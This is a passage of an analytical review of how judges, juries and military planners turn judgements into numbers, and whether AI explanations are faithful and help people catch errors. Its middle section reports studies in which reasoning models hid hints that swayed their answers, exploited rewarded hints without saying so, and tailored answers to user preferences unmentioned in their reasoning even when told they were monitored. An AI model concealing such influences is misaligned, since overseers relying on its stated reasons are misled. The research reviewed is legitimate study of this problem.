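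Eisenberg and colleagues dispute that punitive damages are so erratic. They showed that the facts of real cases predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this result but reply that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A small margin of error in the logarithm is a wide range in dollars. On a base-10 scale, a prediction of 6, give or take 0.5, covers awards from about $300,000 to about $3 million.

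There are two other reasons for caution. All ten cases concerned faulty products, and Sunstein and colleagues leave open whether people would agree as well about other kinds of case, such as discrimination. Exxon paid for the study while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though the researchers say it bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The broad pattern is easier to believe because the concussion experiments, which had nothing to do with Exxon, also found that people were much more reliable at separating mild cases from severe ones than at choosing a sum.

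Sunstein and colleagues suggest limiting jurors to judgements they are good at making. A jury would compare the case with a set of example cases, or rate it on a scale with a fixed top, and a formula based on a large survey would convert the answer into dollars. Unlike a juror's own multiplier, the formula's would be published, so anyone could inspect and criticise it. But somebody would still have to decide that the average person's multiplier is the right one.

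### Numbers from judges

Judges have more practice than jurors, but irrelevant figures affect them too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked US federal magistrate judges how much to award a man seriously injured by a truck. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), the same researchers reported that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to answer in months than in years.

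Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of an initial figure on later judgements. In the best-known experiment on sentencing, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had 52 German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight.

The general anchoring effect has replicated well. The *Many Labs* project (2014) reproduced it in a large international sample, using everyday questions such as how far San Francisco is from New York. A meta-analysis of legal experiments by Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) found a clear average effect, which remained, though smaller, after they corrected for publication bias. It is less certain that obviously meaningless numbers have much effect on sentences. The dice experiment was small, and in the study of injury awards the renovation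 cost had no significant effect after the researchers added controls.

Prosecutors' requests, sentencing guidelines and software risk scores are therefore a more realistic concern than dice. A judge who has read that a defendant's risk of reoffending is 68 percent has an anchor, whether or not the software explains how it produced the number.

### What "beyond reasonable doubt" means as a number

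Courts usually refuse to say how probable guilt must be before a jury may convict. When McCauliff (1982) surveyed US federal judges, their answers for "beyond reasonable doubt" averaged about 90 percent, although some judges said 100 percent. Taken literally, a 100 percent standard would rule out convicting anyone, because evidence never gives complete certainty.

Any such figure implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability of guilt, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is r times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting when

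p / (1 − p) > r

If a judge considers a wrongful conviction r times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a threshold of 90 percent corresponds to r = 9, 95 percent to r = 19, and 99 percent to r = 99. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Interpreting this as r = 10 gives a threshold of about 91 percent. Two judges who answer 90 and 99 percent differ by only 9 percentage points, but the second considers a wrongful conviction 11 times as bad as the first does, relative to a wrongful acquittal.

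The same arithmetic applies to risk scores. If a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30 percent, it implicitly treats detaining someone who would not have reoffended as less than half as bad as releasing someone who reoffends (0.3 / 0.7 is about 0.43). When software shows only the word "high", a vendor or an official has already chosen that ratio, and the judge may not know what it is.

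### How planners estimate civilian deaths

A collateral damage estimate begins with the area that a weapon could damage. In outline, planners work through four steps:

1. They draw this area around the aiming point and check which homes, schools or other civilian objects lie inside it.
2. If there are any, they look for a way to reduce the danger, such as a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, a different angle or a different hour.
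3. If civilians are still at risk, planners estimate how many people are in each building from its floor area, its type and the time of day.
4. They multiply each of these figures by the share of people likely to die, given the weapon and the construction of the building.

The expected number of deaths is the sum over all the buildings:

D = Σ (floor area × people per unit of area × share expected to die)

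In a hypothetical case, a building has 400 square metres of floor inside the danger area. A reference table gives 2.5 people per 100 square metres for housing at night, which makes 10 people. Half of them would probably die, so the estimate is five deaths. If displaced relatives have moved in and doubled the number of residents, the true expected number of deaths is ten, but the estimate stays at five until somebody corrects the density.

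US planners have estimated collateral damage using several programs, including one nicknamed "Bugsplat", and a reference table of population densities. These estimates often omit secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition.

All the terms in the formula are factual, and AI could plausibly improve the estimates of them. For example, a model could use recent video to count the people entering the building instead of relying on a table.

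### From Vietnam to the casualty cut-off value

Armed forces tried to manage wars by numbers long before they used AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to rate how far the South Vietnamese government controlled each village, based on measures such as the enemy's presence. The statistics were sophisticated for their time, but many inputs were subjective and some officials manipulated them. Treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant later became known as the "McNamara fallacy", after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the war.

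The American military also adopted the term "collateral damage" in this period and began to estimate such damage. Early estimates mostly covered buildings and other infrastructure, and only later ones concentrated on civilian deaths. After the September 2001 attacks, planners could count far more using drones and surveillance data.

If the estimate of civilian deaths exceeded the casualty cut-off value, the strike needed senior approval. The United States formally introduced these values in 2011, although reports describe a threshold of 30 in the earlier war in Iraq. Some later values were as low as zero, so any expected civilian death required senior approval. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine as ineffective, but they continued to influence US allies.

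A cut-off value determines when an officer must ask for approval, not whether a strike is lawful. If the value is ten, nine deaths may still be excessive for a minor target, and eleven may not be excessive for a very important one. But an officer in a hurry can easily assume that a strike is acceptable because it needs no approval, and a planner who wants to avoid a delay has a reason to look for assumptions that lower the estimate from eleven to nine.

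*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note, makes a similar case against such metrics. It cites a December 2024 *New York Times* report that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians. This is perhaps a better argument against permissive limits than against limits as such, because under a strict cut-off more strikes must be referred to senior officers.

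### How many deaths experts consider excessive

In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested whether experts can apply the rule of proportionality consistently. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published the results in a law journal as *Unreliable Protection*.

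Participants read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. In one scenario it could bomb the enemy's military headquarters, and in another a fairly small air base. Both targets were next to densely populated areas, there was no less harmful way to attack them, and the opportunity would probably be gone by the next day. Participants could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to state.

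| Group | Headquarters: median limit (middle half of answers) | Air base: median limit (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| US public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The academics and officers seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. In an earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon likewise found that judgements about the proportionality of targeted killings varied with the relevant facts (*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*).

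But the experts disagreed widely on the limit. A quarter of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters would have accepted at most 30 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. Combat experience made no real difference, and neither did an academic's field. However, Americans in both expert groups accepted more deaths than other participants and disagreed more among themselves.

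Much as with punitive damages, people roughly agree on the order of the cases but use very different multipliers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan makes a similar point in *Study Reveals*, the Israel Democracy Institute's account of the research, saying that experts would need a coefficient to turn military value into a permitted number of deaths, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

The spread probably exaggerates how much people in a real headquarters would disagree. The medians for the enemy headquarters come from only 66 academics and 99 officers. Participants were told that bombing it would have "considerable" strategic value but not how far it would help to win the war, so they had to guess, and some of the spread must come from different guesses. Real commanders know more and have legal advisers, but they also have less time and a stake in the result.

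Some participants also read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths. Statman and colleagues conclude that this figure pulled the academics' and the public's limits down towards 30 but did not influence the officers. The effects on academics and the public are themselves doubtful, because neither is statistically significant in the study's appendix. The experiment provides no evidence for critics' fear that estimates and cut-off values anchor commanders.

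The researchers and their commentators disagree about what the findings mean for the proportionality rule. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who responded to the study, argues that the rule was never meant to produce a number and protects civilians mainly by requiring care before an attack and investigation afterwards. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the rule because experts can still recognise extreme cases, but they think courts should rarely convict anyone for breaking it. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers doubt that experts can give much practical guidance and suggest asking instead what a virtuous commander would do.

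### An invented exchange rate

In this invented example, a headquarters scores the military value of every target from 0 to 100. A missile launcher scores 40 and an ammunition store 10, and the collateral damage estimate for each strike is five deaths. The commander approves the strike on the launcher and refuses the one on the store.

The commander has never stated how many points of military value justify one civilian death, but the two decisions limit what that number, k, can be. We assume that the commander approves a strike whenever its military value is at least k times the expected civilian deaths.

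- Approving the launcher means that 40 ≥ 5k, so k is at most 8.
- Refusing the store means that 10 < 5k, so k is more than 2.

The commander then refuses to strike a radar station worth 30 points, again with five expected deaths, so k must be above 6. The next week, the commander approves a strike on a bridge worth 20 points with four expected deaths, which requires k to be 5 or less. No single rate fits all four decisions. The points may have missed something important about the bridge, the war may have been going worse by then, or the commander may have been inconsistent.

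A supporter of human judgement could fairly object to treating k as the correct answer, because the law doesn't require a fixed rate and 20 points may mean different things in different weeks. The calculation is still useful, because a reviewer who has noticed the conflict can ask the commander what was different about the bridge.

Software can forecast the five deaths, and analysts can check such forecasts against later counts. It can also estimate part of the military value, such as how many missiles the launcher would probably fire in the next week. It cannot discover the right k in the same way, because nobody can observe the correct rate after a strike. A model trained on past decisions can only estimate the rate that earlier commanders used.

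Even copying human judgements is difficult. If the officers in the experiment had supplied the training data, the model would have learned a compromise between limits of 30 and 200 that perhaps few of them would have endorsed. The records may also be one-sided. An approved strike gives only an upper bound on k, and refusals are needed to give a lower bound. If the archive contains only approved strikes, a rule with k = 0, which gives civilian lives no weight, fits every record.

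Mordechai Kremnitzer, another commentator on the proportionality study, suggests translating the military advantage into lives as well. If destroying the launcher would save an expected 12 people, the commander can compare 12 lives with five. This makes the comparison more transparent than points do. But the commander must still decide whether a soldier on one side counts the same as a civilian on the other, and a model trained on past strikes would also copy the relative weights used in those strikes.

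### What it would take to explain such a number

Explaining a figure starts with defining what it counts. A casualty estimate of "five" might cover deaths only, or deaths and serious injuries. A "high risk" rating might refer to the risk of violence or of a missed hearing. Many disagreements about numbers are about these categories.

The reader also needs to know the scale and who set it. A judge learns little from a score of 7 out of 10 without knowing how many defendants score higher or how often those with a 7 reoffend. If the software recommends a strike instead of only forecasting deaths, its developers should state the exchange rate it uses and the decisions it learned that rate from. A commander could learn from a design explanation that a value of k came from one headquarters' approvals in a single year of heavy fighting, and might then have good reason to reject it.

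Comparison cases make a number easier to challenge. Sunstein and colleagues found that people who see a single case in isolation tend to place it near the middle of any scale with fixed ends. A jury that knows the awards for three similar injuries has a better basis for its own award, and experiments have found that such information makes awards less variable. Hans and colleagues note that it is difficult to decide which cases are similar. Software that retrieves "comparable" strikes or sentences makes this choice for its user, so it should show which features it matched and include some cases with the opposite result.

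Finally, the explanation should give the uncertainty, which an average can hide. An estimate of five deaths might describe a house where almost exactly five people would die, or a shelter that is probably empty but has a 5 percent chance of holding 100 people, all of whom would be killed. Both estimates fall on the same side of any cut-off value, but a commander who knew about the uncertainty could send a drone to look inside the shelter before deciding.

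## Whether AI explanations match what the system did

When a commander asks how software arrived at a forecast of five deaths, or a judge asks why it scored a defendant 7 out of 10, the explanation needs to match what the software did. A false explanation can be worse than none because it leads the reader to check the wrong thing. Researchers test this match, called faithfulness, by changing the inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

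### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals work

LIME imitates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum, and the weights serve as the reasons. To see the limit of this, take a model with a single input, x, and the output

f(x) = x²

Near x = 1, the best straight line has a slope of +2, so LIME's explanation would be that raising x raises the score. Near x = −1 the slope is −2, so the explanation would be that raising x lowers it. Two defendants scored by the same formula could therefore receive opposite reasons. Each explanation is correct near its own case, but neither describes the whole model. Babic and colleagues explain that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

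The reasons also depend on how wide an area the person running LIME chooses to count as "near". With f(x) = x³ and a case at x = 0, a line through the points at −0.1 and 0.1 has a slope of 0.01, which suggests that x hardly matters, but a line through the points at −1 and 1 has a slope of 1.

SHAP, the other leading method, divides a score among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with two people sharing a taxi. Alice would pay $10 to ride alone, and Bob would pay $15 because his customer rating is worse. Together they pay $20, whoever books.

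| Who books first | Alice adds | Bob adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Bob | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| Average | $7.50 | $12.50 | $20 |

Alice's fair share is $7.50, the average of what she adds to the fare. In SHAP, the riders are inputs such as age and past convictions, and the fare is the score. With 12 inputs, there are about 479 million possible orders, so programs usually approximate the average.

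A model can't simply run without a defendant's age, so SHAP substitutes the ages of other people. The choice of those people can change which factor appears to be the main reason for the same score. Suppose that a 20-year-old's risk score consists of 20 points for age and 15 for convictions. If the comparison is with defendants in general, who average 5 points for age and 10 for convictions, age accounts for 15 points of the difference and convictions for 5. If the comparison is only with other 20-year-olds, who average 20 and 5, age accounts for none of the difference and convictions for all 10 points.

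A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, such as an extra €10,000 of income for a rejected loan applicant. Anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning the case with that change. A counterfactual that passes is faithful to the model, but it may be one of many. Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals per person in a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). A bank could tell an applicant about the counterfactual involving savings and leave out the one involving age.

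### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation would prefer that nobody contest the decision. An engineer looking for faults in a target-recognition model is in a cooperative setting. A vendor defending a risk score against a defendant is in an adversarial one, and an armed force answering investigators after a strike may be too.

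In an adversarial setting, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from one model, the methods disagreed about which input mattered most. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet the explanation method SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels, so a plausible list of factors is not good evidence that a model has learned anything.

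There seems to be no single true answer to how much a defendant's age and convictions each contributed to a complicated model's decision, because several methods of dividing the credit are equally defensible. Other questions about the model do have definite answers. For example, whether the score changes when only the defendant's nationality changes doesn't depend on which method the vendor prefers.

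They therefore advise an examiner who is allowed to query the system to test its decisions directly and ignore the provider's explanations. A regulator could also specify the method, settings and comparison group before any dispute arises. This would remove much of the provider's choice, though the provider would still choose the model.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks much more like a judge's reasons than a list of weights does. To test whether it reflects what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

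*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, with a DeepSeek model that lacked this training. Anthropic ran a similar test later in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures and extends the test to 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions.

| Date of the test | Model | Share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
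|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, non-reasoning | 7% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| 2025, by Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| 2025, by Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| March 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

R1 appears twice with different scores, so the figures depend on the hints and the grading as well as the model. Young found that grading the same 10,276 answers in three ways gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap of a few points between two products therefore means little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is much harder to dismiss.

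In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A judge who receives only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that an auditor with the full record would see.

The most worrying of Anthropic's 2025 results, as Young relays them, is that when reinforcement learning trained models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

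*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider option D and find a sound argument for it. The written argument would then be incomplete rather than false. Still, a judge would want to know if one party's unsupported assertion had determined what the software examined.

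### Hints inside documents

The hints in these tests are in the question itself, while court and military software takes much of its information from files, messages and databases. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with clues to what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clue concerned the user's politics. It appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. In both cases, the model either received a plain summary of the preference or had to infer it from raw material such as emails.

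Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning for answers that matched the preference recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from the user's message to the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

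This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice test that the clue caused the answer, because an answer can match a preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced that problem by counting only scenarios in which the same model took no firm position without the clue. If military systems behave similarly, an email revealing which target a commander favours could influence a recommendation without being mentioned in the stated reasons.

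### Whether explanations predict behaviour

Language models' explanations do better by Zerilli's proposed standard, which is that an explanation should let people predict the system's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) had other AI models predict how a model would respond to an altered version of a case, with and without its explanation of its answer to the original. The explanations improved predictions for every model studied, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

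The explanations are informative, but they can mislead in the cases that matter. When asked whether to swerve in a situation involving pedestrians, one model gave an explanation that was misleading about what it would do if the pedestrians' genders were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

It is unclear whether more capable models will solve this. In September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reported on models that had to edit a text so that their own answer would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. The February study, however, found no clear relationship with size among proprietary models.

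Explanations of past mistakes look less reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) describes a test in which six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, were told the correct answer, and were then asked to explain their reasoning. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. An investigator who asks a system why it recommended a mistaken strike should probably treat the reply as a hypothesis to test.

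### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also bypass the written reasoning and examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a word. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula trained to detect one property from those numbers, so it can't find properties that nobody thought to look for.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a more open-ended tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two models together. One turns a set of activations into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The pair scores higher when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals.

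In a test resembling the hint experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after giving it a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, although it had always given an odd one without the formula. It never mentioned the reward, but the text produced from its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the activations. Odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the text they edited described something that influenced the answer.

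The tool's texts also contain false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. The texts were more reliable on general themes than on details. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good rebuilding score can't guarantee that the text is true. Suppose the first model always wrote "launcher" for "farm truck" and "farm truck" for "launcher", and the second model always swapped them back. The rebuilt numbers would be just as accurate, but an analyst reading the text would mistake one for the other every time.

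In October 2026, Denamganaï tested the tool on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. An AI monitor had to pick the one true description of a conversation from nine. The other eight each contained one or two false claims. When the monitor read the tool's text, it closed about 12 percent of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one for Qwen, and about 25 percent for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it closed more than 90 percent.

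Denamganaï also tested whether the tool would report that a hint had caused the model's answer. The tool's texts never mentioned the hint, although a linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had caused the answer. The odd-number experiment suggests that versions of the tool built for larger models may do better, but a court could not yet rely on one to certify a model's reasons.

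### The same test for people

These hint tests have no human comparison group, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25 percent cannot be compared with a human figure. A human figure would be harder to obtain than a model's, because a model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt. People would remember it, so researchers would have to compare separate groups.

Suppose that 10 of 100 people choose D without the hint and 40 of 100 choose it with the hint. The hint changed about 30 of the 40 answers, but nobody can tell which 30. If 12 of the 40 people mention the professor, then between 18 and 28 of those 30 people (60 to 93 percent) did not mention the hint that changed their answer.

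The experiments with shoppers and federal judges suggest that people also leave factors that influenced them out of their explanations, but both tasks are too different from a multiple-choice test to rank people against models.

The evidence shows that a judge or commander can't take an AI system's explanation at face value. This weakens the equal-standard argument, which relies on engineers extracting reasons from the software, because those reasons may have had little to do with the output. It doesn't show that people explain themselves better. A stronger argument for a higher standard is that researchers can easily measure the problem in software, as Young did with 41,832 runs. A vendor could meet a rule requiring only "an explanation" by supplying a fluent paragraph. A court buying a research tool could instead require the vendor to report how often the tool's reasoning omits a planted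 influence, including influences hidden in case files.

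## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. The higher-standard view assumes that a commander or judge who knows why the software made a recommendation will be better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Researchers have to count how often people follow the software's good advice as well as its bad advice. If an explanation simply makes people trust the software more, they will follow more of both. An explanation helps them catch errors only if they reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good.

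### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some could see how the model worked. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

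In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this simple version were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a more complicated model with hidden workings. Everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The model badly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment because it counted every bathroom at full value. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price to compare estimates with. But people who could see the workings also made worse estimates for a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results.

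Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and transparency no longer did harm. In the fourth, a warning that the layout was unusual also removed the disadvantage.

Many bail scores are transparent models of this kind. A judge following how two missed hearings add points to the score might overlook a note in the file that the defendant was in hospital on both dates.

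### More detail and more agreement

A newer experiment found a similar problem with more detailed advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of breaking down the advice of an AI system that used several types of data. The advice was right 75 percent of the time. With a richer interface, participants followed more of the right advice than with a plainer one (77.4 percent versus 67.8 percent) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 percent versus 43.8 percent).

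Whether the richer interface is better depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right, f the share of right advice that people follow, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, as in a yes-or-no decision, then

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

The table applies this formula to three levels of AI accuracy, assuming that people would keep following and rejecting advice at the same rates.

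| Share of AI advice that is right | Human accuracy with the plainer interface | Human accuracy with the richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The richer interface therefore helps when the AI is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong. An armed force might introduce such an interface after good test results, then find that it makes decisions worse when the enemy starts using decoys. In the experiment, people with either interface would also have done better by always accepting the advice, which was right 75 percent of the time.

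Earlier research had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI. Most of these experiments predate current language models.

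For language models, the type of explanation seems to matter. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Questions designed to make people reason about an answer also helped them spot flawed claims. Readers can check an answer against a source the model did not write, but a paragraph of reasons may only make the answer more persuasive.

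An explanation may reassure people even if they never read it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that the mere belief that an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason. This was consumer research, but it suggests that a "Why this target?" button could make analysts more confident even when they don't press it.

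### Advice about targets

The main military experiments tested bare recommendations, without explanations. They measure automation bias, which is overreliance on automated systems.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These figures combine changes that corrected errors with changes that introduced them, so they don't show who was best at catching errors.

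In a follow-up that did separate them, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

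Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were far more common. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, where keeping that answer was not a rejection of advice.

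Another result is more useful for deciding what to tell operators. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Civilians responded almost the same way to both statements. If such statements are accurate, the cadets' response is sensible and doesn't depend on knowing how the software works, which gives the justification view some support.

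In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much greater deference. Participants watched a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to remember which symbol was on one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

| Experiment | Participants | Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy after the robot disagreed |
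|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory | 135 | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online | 423 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless. They changed their minds mostly when they were unsure. In the laboratory, people who reversed an answer had initially been 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. Asking for a second opinion when unsure is reasonable, but they wrongly assumed that the robot was competent.

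In an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35 percent of participants identified a person as a terrorist after learning that an AI system had done so, while nobody chose that person without the AI's advice. One participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

Mistrusting a system can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot the aircraft down. An explanation that only made operators more sceptical would not necessarily save lives.

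Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were cadets rather than serving officers. Little is known about how an explanation would affect an experienced targeting officer.

### Predicting when AI will fail

A supervisor who can tell when software is about to fail may not need an explanation from it. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can predict such failures, using 119 students and a video game in which the player lands a spaceship. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by a person and by an AI system, then predicted whether each landing would succeed. The person and the AI system had the same success rate in the recordings.

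The students correctly predicted about 68 percent of the human landings and 59 percent of the AI landings. They did no better or worse when they knew whether a human or the AI was flying, so the gap was probably due to the way the AI flew. People tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI often came down to one side and slid across.

The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves felt more confident in their predictions but were no more accurate. Expertise in a task may therefore give supervisors false confidence that they can foresee an AI system's mistakes.

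This modestly supports Hill's argument that people tolerate human opacity because they know roughly what to expect from one another. But the students had only just learned the game and received no feedback on their predictions. An analyst who has used the same software for a year might have learned how it tends to behave, though an update could change that behaviour.

### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence from court comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) dates to 2017–2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants based on their age and criminal history. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the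 age and criminal record they were based on, and a recommendation on bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it. The proportion of defendants who had to post cash bail barely changed, and the judge's decisions became no more accurate.

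Measuring accuracy was difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. The researchers got round this by comparing the two groups. The number of defendants wrongly required to post bail can be written as

wrongly required = all who would have behaved − those who would have behaved and did not have to post bail

The researchers can observe the second term on the right. The first is unknown, but random assignment makes it about equal in both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

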